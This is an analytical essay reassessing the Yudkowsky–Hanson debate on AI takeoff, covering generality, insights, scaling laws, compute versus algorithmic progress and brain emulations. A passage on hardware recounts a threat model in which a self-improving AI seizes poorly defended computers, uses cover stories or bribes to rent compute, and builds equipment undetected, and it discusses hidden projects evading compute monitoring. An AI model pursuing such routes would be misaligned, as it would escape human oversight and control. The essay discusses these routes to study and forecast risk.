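Yudkowsky made a similar claim in a post of 3 December 2008, so it doesn't matter much whether his memory was right. He wrote that human abilities are the finished products of an economy inside the brain, in which specialised parts pass information to one another. He compared expecting human-like performance in only one field to expecting a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He made an exception for machines like Deep Blue, which beat people at chess by specialised, inhuman methods. But he doubted that anyone could replace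 a human in biology research without building something "able to learn many different jobs".

This is a clear prediction that human-level AI will be broad, but not that it will be simple. If anything, the toaster comparison suggests something complicated, with many production lines and a whole mind behind each product.

Yudkowsky conceded this in 2021. He said that GPT-3, with a simpler architecture, generalized more than he had told Hanson complex architectures would. 1a3orn is therefore a little unfair to describe him as claiming that he had predicted simple architectures would generalize very well. He was claiming that he had been closer to the truth than Hanson but had not gone far enough. That deserves some credit, but less than a correct forecast would. If two people guess that a jar holds 100 and 200 sweets and it holds 1,000, the second guess is closer, but neither person had a good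 way of estimating. In a later conversation with Ngo in the same series, Yudkowsky said that the person who had made something like an advance prediction of GPT-3 was Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

Hanson's position is also uncertain. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky guessed that Hanson imagined a world of many AIs, each about as good as a human in its own speciality and none able to do everything. He warned that he might be criticizing "a straw misrepresentation". At Jane Street, Hanson was more tentative, calling it an open question how much of a brain's usefulness comes from being a good thinker in general and how much from knowing many particular things. He said most employees are useful partly because they have learned a particular job. By 2019 he was telling AI Impacts that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

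That position doesn't require a separate tool for every job. In a 2017 discussion of AlphaGo Zero, a LessWrong commenter pointed out that people build wardrobes and many other things by combining tools such as saws and screwdrivers, without needing a special wardrobe-building tool. A mind made this way could do jobs nobody had designed it for. So GPT-3's app doesn't directly refute Hanson, though he would presumably have expected people to design most of the tools one by one, which OpenAI hadn't done.

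### Breadth, simplicity and the number of ideas

People who score this part of the debate often treat three claims as one: that a capable AI will have a simple design, that it will be able to do many kinds of work, and that building it will take only a few insights. Any of these can be true without the others. Fitting a straight line to data is a simple method with a narrow use. A modern economy can do almost anything, but it is very complex. 1a3orn gives the example of a rocket, which needs only a few basic ideas to steer but still has a very complicated design.

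Yudkowsky was right that one architecture would learn many kinds of work. As of December 2026, the same general-purpose models write software, translate, summarize legal documents and work on research mathematics, and several of the year's AI proofs of long-open conjectures came from models of this kind. Specialized systems still do very well on well-defined problems. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, is impressive at predicting the shapes of proteins, though it can't do anything else. But Yudkowsky had allowed for that sort of success in 2008. Biologists also have to decide which questions to ask, read the literature, plan experiments and write up the results, and only general AI systems can help with all of this.

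It is less clear what makes them broad. GPT-3's training text covered nearly every subject people write about. A defender of Hanson could say that its developers did train it in many specific areas, but all at once and in a single network. Yudkowsky has said something similar. In late 2021 he debated the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that GPT-3 had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought it was less deeply general than a chimpanzee but covered more subjects because it had memorized shallow patterns from an enormous amount of data.

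Hanson and Yudkowsky had discussed a version of this problem at Jane Street, using the example of intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and Yudkowsky took this as weak evidence for a single general ability. Hanson replied that the pattern doesn't show there is one thing a builder could put into a machine. Perhaps people who are clever in one way tend to have children with people who are clever in another, and their children inherit both abilities. Or perhaps some brains have more of a resource that every task uses. His caution applies to language models too. Newer models usually beat older ones on most tests at once, but they have usually also had more data and computing power.

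Stronger evidence comes from cases where training in one area improves performance in another. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, using examples that were almost all in English and rarely involved computer code. The resulting models still sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and could answer questions about code. This transfer is modest, but it suggests that at least some of the models' breadth comes from shared machinery rather than from many separate skills stored in one model.

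Yudkowsky told Ngo he suspected that adding more layers to such a model wouldn't be enough to produce an AI as general as a human, because the training didn't exercise deep enough patterns of problem-solving. Later models don't test this cleanly, because developers made them larger but also added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Ten insights or thousands

The number of insights mattered more to the takeoff dispute than the other two claims did. In July 2011 Hanson wrote that the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If a few very large ones remain, a team that finds one can build an AI that is better than everybody else at finding the next, and might soon be far ahead. No single discovery gives anyone much of a lead if only small ones remain.

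At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that building a mind would take "about ten more insights". He said it was definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. To get this figure, he took the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causes and probabilities as an example of one insight. He looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science, compared what researchers understood with what they didn't, and estimated how many more insights of that size were missing. He also argued that a brain's design must be fairly compact, because human DNA holds only about 750 megabytes of information, most of it apparently junk, and has to describe the rest of the body as well. He admitted that all this was more intuitive judgment than calculation.

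*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Yudkowsky put the number of insights at about ten in one place and at one or two in another, but in Hanson and Yudkowsky the two figures refer to different things. Ten was the number of insights still needed to build a working mind. Hanson later said that a machine in a basement would need a whole series of powerful discoveries to outcompete the world, and Yudkowsky replied that one or two would probably be enough. He expected most of the ideas behind the first real AI to be public, and thought a few private ones could decide who won.

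Hanson argued that big insights are rare. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, like those that gradually made locomotives faster and more efficient. Ideas that help with a wide range of things are rarer still, and usually need many smaller ideas to make them work. An insight that improved thinking in general would have to help with every mental task, so it would be about as rare as an idea can be. Hanson, a former AI researcher, added that veterans of the field tended to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. He thought the sizes of insights probably follow something like a power law, with a few big ones and a great many small ones.

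In 2016, a reader of Hanson's blog gave the example of Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. A program first beat the best human players in 2015, and its developer listed the sources of its improvement of roughly 400 Elo points over the last year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and the rest came from many small ones. The two largest changes supplied around 40% of the gain, but the program would have been much weaker without the others.

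Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that GPT-4, released in March 2023, improved on GPT-3 through a hundred or so little things, and 1a3orn took this as support for Hanson. A commenter on the audit disagreed, arguing that the transformer was the important idea and is very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using much more computing power, along with the engineering needed to use it.

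The transformer is a neural-network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Each word (or piece of a word) in a text has a list of numbers representing it. From that list, the network computes three others: a query *q*, which represents what the word is looking for, a key *k*, which represents what it has to offer, and a value *v*, which holds the information it will pass on. To update word *i*, the network compares the word's query with the key of each word *j* that it is allowed to see, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

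*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists being compared. The network then adds up the values *v*ⱼ, each multiplied by its weight *a*ᵢⱼ. This step, called attention, lets the network combine the word "it" with information from the noun it refers to, even if the noun is several sentences back. A small ordinary network then processes each word separately. A large language model repeats these two steps dozens of times, and a working version of the whole design fits in a few hundred lines of code.

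The commenter bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with extremely simple code and no more than two new insights beyond GPT-3. The commenter argued that the first system to reach a new level often contains many clumsy fixes, which people remove once they better understand what is going on.

DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, is a reasonable test. It performed about as well as the GPT-4 models of the time, and the company published its design. It is still recognizably a transformer, but it uses only a small part of the network for each word, spreads work evenly among the network's parts by a new method, compresses attention to save memory, is trained to predict more than one step ahead, and does arithmetic with less precise numbers. That is more than two ideas and far fewer than a hundred, unless one also counts the engineering that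 made them work together. The commenter was right that the design would stay simple at its core, but efficiency seems to have come from accumulated refinements, much as Hanson would have expected.

What the first builder needs matters most for takeoff. If somebody eventually rebuilds GPT-4 from two clean ideas, that will help later builders, but it wouldn't have helped a small team get there first, when nobody knew which of the hundred details could be left out. 1a3orn also gave this point to Hanson for a similar reason, arguing that if the question is how much work it takes to reach human-level AI, the answer looks like many small improvements.

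Yudkowsky's number isn't absurd, though. A list of only the major ideas behind today's systems, such as the transformer, training on huge amounts of text and learning from checkable answers, might well have about ten entries. But he was wrong about what kind of ideas they would be. He expected deep insights into how intelligence works, comparable to Pearl's on causality. Most are instead methods for training a network, and the people who discovered them often couldn't explain very well why they worked.

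### Rising ability without rising complexity

In the 2017 discussion of AlphaGo Zero, someone asked what evidence would persuade people who agreed with Hanson. One commenter, who found Hanson's view more convincing than Yudkowsky's, named a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems "gradually increasing in capability without any increase in complexity". In such a record, researchers would adjust a component by hand for a while, then find a new method that let the system learn it, and this would happen with one component after another. Progress that came from adding subsystems and covering special cases, as it does in most software, would favour Hanson.

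The core of language models has passed this test fairly well so far. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many weights as its predecessor, GPT-2, and nearly the same design. Many later models divide part of each layer into "experts" and send each word to only a few of them. The network learns during training where to send each word, and the divisions rarely match human subjects such as chemistry or law.

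Systems now also learn components that people used to tune by hand. A few years before GPT-3, a company that wanted software to translate, summarize and sort its customers' complaints would usually have used three separate systems. One model can now do all three jobs. In 2022 users discovered that language models gave better answers if told to reason step by step, and developers later trained models to do this without being told.

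The system around the model, however, looks rather like the toolbox, which favours Hanson. An AI agent of 2026 can search the web, run programs, keep notes in files, control a browser and hand parts of a job to other copies of itself. Other software controls what it is allowed to do and monitors it for problems. A system that proves theorems may also use a proof checker and a library of formal mathematics that took people years to write.

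One way to judge how much these surroundings matter is to remove most of them. In 2025 the SWE-agent team released a stripped-down version, about a hundred lines long, of its program for repairing software with language models. It gives the model a command line and little else. With a strong model of that year, it fixed about 65% of the faults in a widely used test set, far more than the original, more elaborate program had fixed with the weaker models of 2024. Better models needed less help from the software around them, at least for this kind of work. However, the command line gives access to thousands of programs written by people, so the agent still relied on existing tools, although it chose which ones to use.

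So the test favours Yudkowsky if complexity means the parts that people have to design, and Hanson if it means everything a system contains. The detail that Hanson considered so important is still there, mostly in weights learned during training or in tools that already existed. I think the first measure matters more for takeoff, because detail that a machine can learn requires computing power and data, while detail that people have to add by hand takes a large community years of work.

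### Why Hanson expected AI to take a century

Hanson's view of intelligence also shaped his forecasts. In 2008 he accepted the opinion of most veteran AI researchers that hand-written AI was many decades away. In 2012 he made a rough estimate from what AI researchers told him about progress in their own fields. If a typical field had covered a tenth of the distance to human ability in twenty years, it would take about two hundred years to cover all of it at the same pace. He concluded that AI was probably at least a century away, and in 2019 he told AI Impacts much the same thing.

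Hanson thought of human-level AI as something that could do nearly every mental task in the economy, which made it more like a whole nation than one firm's product. If each field needs its own tools, averaging progress over many fields makes sense, because a breakthrough in Go hardly changes the average and the slowest fields delay human-level AI. But if one method can learn most of the tasks, past average progress is a poor guide to how long the rest will take, because fields that have been stuck for decades can all start advancing at about the same time. Something like this happened with language models.

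Hanson also argued that AI was unlikely to arrive unexpectedly soon. Suppose AI is two hundred years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 0.5% each year, or roughly 5% over a decade. Hanson thought even that was too high, because progress usually comes in many small steps. The total time should then vary much less, perhaps by 10% either way, and people should be able to tell when they are getting close. He said he would be very surprised to hear anyone with broad experience in AI say that we were almost there.

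Hanson knew that surveys of AI researchers gave shorter estimates, often forty or fifty years. He distrusted them because the answers depended on the wording. Asking when most people would lose their jobs to machines produced dates about twice as far away as asking when machines would be able to do nearly everything. He reasoned that these two dates should be close together if machines can do everything more cheaply.

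That was a fair criticism of the surveys, but his own forecast now looks worse than theirs. By late 2026, many people who follow AI most closely expect it to outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work within a few years, and some experienced researchers do say that we are almost there. They could be wrong, and machines are still much less capable at physical work, where Hanson's remark that AI couldn't yet handle all the messy little problems an insect solves holds up better. Still, a forecast of a century or more allowed for very little of the progress of the past seven years.

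### Brain emulations

Hanson thought that ems, working computer copies of particular human brains, would probably come before AI, partly because of his forecast for AI. In 2008 he estimated that ems would take two to six decades, sooner than he expected hand-written AI. He described his disagreement with Yudkowsky about which would come first as modest.

Ems also fit Hanson's view of the mind. If a brain's power comes from millions of useful details, copying them all is easier than working out what they are and rewriting them. At Jane Street he called emulation the most likely way for "the content that's in our heads" to end up in computers. It would work without anyone understanding the content, as long as the scan and the model of the brain cells were accurate enough.

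This is the clearest miss in his forecasts, though a small one. In 2024 scientists completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, and a wiring map is still a long way from a working copy. Hanson's predicted order has failed, but his range for ems doesn't begin until 2028, so that estimate could still be right. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives this item to Yudkowsky but counts it as only a small update, because both men said their estimates were very uncertain.

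*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* goes further and suggests that the slow progress of ems probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. That is true of his detailed picture of a world run by ems, but less true of his argument that many firms would advance together, which he based on how innovation spreads and which doesn't depend on what kind of machine does the thinking. His reason for favouring ems, that machines would have to take over what was already in people's heads, has also held up better than his forecast.

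Yudkowsky avoided this kind of mistake by refusing to give a date. He wrote, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either", and he doubted that even a much better understanding of intelligence would tell him how long an AI would take to solve a problem nobody had solved before. He was right that AI would come before ems, but because he named no decade, he gets no credit for foreseeing that AI would advance as soon as it did. Hanson gave numbers and explained where they came from, so we can see that the averaging was the weak step.

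## Whether computing power or better algorithms would drive progress

On 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky suspected that a mind needs less hardware than the roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated. Twenty years earlier, Moravec had predicted the speed of 2008's computers about correctly. He had also calculated that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. In a comment reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky wrote that one could probably build a roughly human-level mind on an ordinary desktop of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He thought evolution hadn't designed the brain very cleverly, and that neurons firing only about a hundred times a second must force it to use very wasteful methods. He called his guess a "very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

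Five days later, in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", he mocked plans for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to work out how many operations the brain performs each second, raise the money for a supercomputer that performs as many, and use it to run the best neural networks available. Another was to wait for the internet to become intelligent, and another was to evolve a mind from scratch. He said that much of the appeal lay in imagining yourself "hitting the AI problem with a really big rock". He compared people with such plans to alchemists, who memorized things to do with acid when they needed chemistry. He conceded that copying a brain or evolving one would eventually work, given enough resources, but he did not say the same of running neural networks on a supercomputer, the plan closest to what AI companies later did.

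Hanson replied that some systems may just be "a mass of details", and that anyone counting on future insights has to ask how often they occur. He made his main claim about hardware in his July 2011 summary of the Jane Street debate, where he wrote that most AI successes come "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more ...". He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to content and computing power, and only a little to new designs.

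In another post of 2 December, Yudkowsky argued that more hardware helps a good AI design far more than a bad one, which gains little from it. He wouldn't fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. But an AI that was already slowly improving itself might take over the internet's poorly defended computers, and even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, that would be a big jump. He thought computing power had grown far beyond anyone's knowledge of how to make computers think, so the right design would already have plenty of hardware to run on. He and Hanson therefore disagreed about whether AI in 2008 was short of computing power or ideas.

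### The big rock

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest for recognizing objects in photographs. Its basic design went back to the 1980s, but its builders could train a much larger version, on over a million labelled pictures, in less than a week with two graphics chips made for video games. This closely matches what Hanson had described the year before. Language models then followed the same pattern for longer. According to *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total.

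Hanson was less right about why. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. On those figures, about three quarters of the growth in training compute came from companies spending more money, and the rest from cheaper hardware. The method was not very old either, since the Transformer had existed for only three years when OpenAI used it for GPT-3.

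### Scaling laws

Companies were willing to spend so much partly because they could predict what they would get for it. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of data it learns from. OpenAI researchers published influential scaling laws in 2020, and a DeepMind team revised them in 2022. The DeepMind formula is

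*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the model's average error over a long text. If the model gave a probability *p* to the piece of text that actually came next, its error there is −ln *p*. *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of pieces of text it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because no model can always guess the next word. *A* and *B* set how large the other two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The DeepMind team's fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Using ten times as many weights therefore cuts the middle term by a little over half, and using ten times as much text cuts the last term by a little under half.

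Training a model with *N* weights on *D* pieces of text takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, because for each piece, every weight takes part in roughly two operations to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A developer with a fixed computing budget therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion pieces of text. The error formula attributes 0.05 of its error to limited size and 0.25 to limited data, so Gopher had far too little text for its size. DeepMind then used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. Chinchilla's corresponding errors were 0.08 and 0.16, and it was the better model. A 2024 replication cast doubt on the formula's exact constants but not its general shape.

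If a developer always splits the budget well, the part of the error above the floor *E* is proportional to *C*^−γ, where *C* is the total number of operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured γ at 0.093 in small Transformers. The DeepMind result was 0.154, with different data and a different way of cutting text into pieces. Each halving of the error above the floor multiplies the computing needed by about 1,700 with the lower figure and about 90 with the higher one.

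A scaling law predicts steady progress, with no sudden jump or halt, but each step requires much more computing power than the last. It doesn't predict what a model will be able to do at a given level of error. It also describes only one method, and a better method can have a different law.

The laws still describe this kind of training fairly well, but they explain less of what developers do than they did in 2022. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) notes that the leading models now train on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Developers have also gained a great deal from reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out. The best score on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September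 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That speed-up came from a new method, although reasoning models also use far more computing power per answer.

The scaling laws also make better methods more necessary. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) considers a developer with the same physical resources every year. Without efficiency gains, the developer's total computing grows by the same amount each year, so each further drop in error takes much longer than the last. If efficiency keeps doubling, the total grows exponentially and progress can continue at a reasonable pace.

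### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually compare hardware and methods by converting both into "effective compute". If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the computing, they count it as tripling the computing power that a developer already has. Suppose that physical computing grows fourfold in a year and better methods triple its value. Effective compute then grows twelvefold, and on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the share due to methods is

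ln 3 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 4) ≈ 44%

If computing grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI now estimates, the same tripling would give methods 41% of the credit. Growth in computing is fairly easy to measure, but improvement in methods isn't. The tripling comes from an influential 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. In February 2026 Ho reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and raised his best guess to tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his answer might be different on another day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the computing needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and reaches the much higher figure in its title. The table shows how much credit methods would get under each estimate if computing grows fivefold a year.

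| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public designs and text collections, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 22% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× | 32% |
| Ho's 2024 study | First stage of training, language models | 3× | 41% |
| Ho's 2026 best guess | All training, including data and reinforcement learning | 10× | 59% |
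| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level of ability | 60× | 72% |

Depending on the estimate, the answer can be almost anything between a fifth and three quarters. None of the estimates supports either man's stronger statements, since new methods are more than a minor addition and hardware is clearly not secondary.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives a much higher figure for hardware. It compares 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and finds that computing explains 80–90% of performance among the best models of the time. But its comparison over time starts with Llama 2, an open-weight model well behind GPT-4 when it came out, and ends with the enormous GPT-4.5. Computing grew almost 5,000-fold between those two models, whereas growth of fivefold a year would give only 25-fold over two years.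 Using 25-fold and the paper's estimate that shared improvements in method were worth a factor of 7.5 lowers the share for computing to about 60%.

Better methods also include better data, which makes the debate harder to judge. Patel and Han took one published model design and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Over the period, newer text brought a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. The newer collections draw on far more of the web, and their makers use software to select the pages most useful for training. Ho also suspects that most of the measured progress comes from data.

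Hanson would classify better text as content. He expected progress to come mostly from content and hardware and little from design, and the small-model results fit that quite well. But they probably understate the contribution of design. Patel and Han think work on models was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of computing usable at all. Training becomes unstable or runs out of memory as models grow, and many of the best-known inventions of those years fixed such problems. A test on small models measures almost none of that benefit.

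### Ideas that need big machines

Dividing the credit this way assumes that a good idea yields the same proportional gain on a small machine as on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption and found it wrong for the most important idea.

They first removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same error. Most changes were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but testing all the changes together showed only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even with generous allowances for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement in small models. Ho's 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023.

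They then compared Transformers at several sizes with LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. It needed about 8 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend holds up to the scale of the large training runs of 2023, the early Transformer is about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM there. Splitting the budget the Chinchilla way multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360, which is much closer to Ho's figure.

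Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that much of the reported trend is an artefact. He imagines that researchers adopt the Transformer in 2018, have no further ideas and build bigger ones until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with size, a study that uses LSTMs as the baseline will report seven years of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues quantify a similar case, in which the same series of models improves in efficiency by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

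These results rest on a long extrapolation, which Ho calls heroic. The largest LSTM runs used under 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude below the sizes that matter. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also describes the Transformer as dependent on scale, but identifies several other inventions that help even when computing is very limited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models through their test scores, assumes that gains don't depend on scale, but only because there was too little data to check.

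If the finding holds, it partly supports both men. The Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and it is the kind of large insight that Yudkowsky expected and Hanson thought was very rare. But most of its benefit appears only on very expensive machines, which a small team working in a basement could not have afforded.

### Sending the methods back to 2008

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders imagine a time machine that could send the AI researchers of 2008 either today's chips or today's research papers. They think the papers would have done more, because people could have built or bought more hardware once they knew what to run on it, whereas the chips would have sat idle until somebody had the right idea.

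Rough arithmetic can test this. The fastest computer of 2008, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, performed about 10^15 operations a second. A single modern AI chip does about as many, though less precisely. Mertens and colleagues found that the smallest model from a major developer to get a modest score on a hard multiple-choice exam needed about 2.5 × 10^21 operations to train, which Roadrunner could have done in a month. The resulting program would have amazed people in 2008. DeepSeek-V3, the GPT-4 rival from late 2024, used 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion pieces of text, so training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would have taken Roadrunner a century.

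Old methods achieve surprisingly little even with a great deal of new hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that an LSTM trained with as much computing as a large 2023 run would only match a modern model trained with about 4 × 10^18 operations, which Roadrunner could perform in a little over an hour. So the defenders seem to be right about the first few years after new chips arrive without new algorithms.

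But the papers contain the results of experiments run on later chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances, which found that the largest ones took a lot of computing power to develop and confirm. Researchers test many ideas that look good in small models but fail in large ones, and a time traveller would spare them those tests. Today's small models are also good partly because they were trained on text written by larger models, which nobody could have produced in 2008.

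I don't think this fully answers the defenders. The Transformer was already about six times as efficient as an LSTM in the smallest comparisons, which took around 10^15 operations, or several hours on a good desktop of 2008. Someone could have found it then and seen that it was better, but not that its lead would keep growing, so they would have had little reason to spend millions of dollars on a bigger one. Ideas were scarce in 2008, as Yudkowsky thought, but people needed better hardware to tell which ideas were worth having.

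### Running a model on a small machine

Another reply is that training takes a data centre but running the finished model doesn't. A model uses about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token, and a good 2008 desktop could do about 50 billion a second. Compressed, the weights would take up about 3.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a well-equipped machine. It would have written perhaps two or three words a second. A typical desktop from 1996 would have needed more than a minute for each word, and its memory could have held only about a hundredth of the model.

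Small models have also become much better. Ho cites gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. It does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad exam, took about the same amount of computing to train, and runs on a good laptop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of running an open-weight model to get a fixed score on graduate science questions falls by a factor of 3.2 each year, not counting savings from cheaper chips. At that rate, the price falls a thousandfold in six years. This is evidence that a given level of ability needs far less hardware than the first models to reach it used, and Yudkowsky deserves some credit for expecting that.

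This only partly supports Yudkowsky's claim about the desktop. The AI systems that compete with human experts in 2026 run on racks of specialized chips, and nobody has run one on a desktop from 2008. Yudkowsky was also describing a mind, which would presumably keep learning, while a model running on a laptop usually has fixed weights. Training gpt-oss-20b on that 2008 desktop would have taken about 200,000 years.

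The cheap models also depend on expensive ones. Byrnes thinks prices have fallen mainly because developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, which is called distillation. As the large models improve, so do the small ones trained on them. According to Ho, researchers usually count only the computing used to train the small model and leave out the computing used to train the large one. A small group can use distillation to get a good model cheaply, but only if someone else has already built a better one.

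### Are the researchers the problem?

In his 2021 conversations with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that a lot of the interesting recent results had come from people spending huge amounts on computing. He attributed this to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to a basic fact about computer science, and thought cleverer people would have needed much less computing power.

This could well be true. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, so far more efficient learning is possible. Training has also become much cheaper. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model to match it for $73, about 600 times less, with a program called nanochat. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better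 learning methods for 5, tuning the software to the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. These are guesses, but if they are about right, OpenAI used a hundred times more computing than it had to.

On the other hand, a hundredfold saving in seven years, from many sources, is far smaller than the saving needed to run a human-level mind on a 1996 desktop. Byrnes also estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer add up to a factor of about ten at most. If researchers were overlooking huge savings within the current approach, the thousands of people looking for them would probably have found more.

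Byrnes himself thinks instead that people quickly get close to the best that any one approach can do, and then have to find a different one to make much more progress. He expects one that will learn without a vast supply of human text and need very little computing power, and he thinks it could arrive suddenly. This is probably the best current case for something like Yudkowsky's original picture, but nobody has yet shown that such a method works, and Byrnes says that the history of language models isn't strong evidence for his prediction.

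Researchers' limits don't really excuse Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast, because he was predicting what real people would build, and they turned out to need large amounts of computing power. His explanation could still matter later if AI systems without those limits take over the research.

### Why hardware matters for takeoff

If a human-level mind could run on an old desktop, any small team might be close to building one without anyone else knowing. The mind could also make its first improvements without buying anything. A project that depends on scarce chips is slower and much easier to see. Epoch AI reports that a data centre drawing a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre in November 2026, in Memphis, had computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Outsiders can count the cooling units from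 the air and look up the power contracts. The expense also limits who can compete.

Hanson had made a similar point about factories just before Yudkowsky's guess about desktops. He wrote that the more an AI depended on distant manufacturers, the harder it would be for it to build undetected "the physical equipment it needs to take over the world". Yudkowsky replied that a clever enough AI would invent cover stories or pay bribes. It could use the same methods to rent computing power, or it could break into other people's machines, as he had suggested in his post that day. Stolen computers scattered across the internet would be good for running extra copies of a model but much worse for training a larger one, because the chips must constantly exchange corrections and most home connections are far too slow for that.

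*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a world in which better algorithms also depend on computing power, because researchers need it for their experiments. In this model, if the growth of computing power halves, so does the growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A secret project with a fixed stock of chips would fall behind in both computing power and algorithms.

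This protection may weaken. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain dangerous AI, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A thousandfold drop would take about six years at the slowest rate and less than two at the fastest. Dangerous training could then move to clusters too small to monitor, and perhaps eventually to a single consumer graphics card.

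The work on scale suggests that small projects gain less than these rates imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at around 10^16 operations, better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain over a decade, less than the gain from hardware. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold drop in the computing that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score, but the best models kept getting larger over the same period. A hidden team with few chips can therefore expect to match what the leaders did some years ago, which may be dangerous enough. To overtake them, it would need a method that does far more with a small machine than any found since 2008.

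## Whether one AI could use what another had learned

A project that found a much better method would stay ahead only as long as nobody else could use it. Suppose ten projects each make one unit of progress a month, then one doubles its output. If no project can use another's work, the leader moves twice as fast as the others. If each can use half of what the other nine produce, the leader advances 6.5 units a month and the others 6, so the leader is only 8% faster. Yudkowsky expected something close to the first case and Hanson something close to the second.

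### Apples and steam cars

On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone writing a new AI program could buy "cognitive content" for it off the shelf, meaning things another system had already worked out rather than raw examples. A chess programmer could get records of old games, but the program still had to do its own learning. Yudkowsky found it very hard to imagine any two of the designs he had seen proposed at conferences on general AI exchanging content directly.

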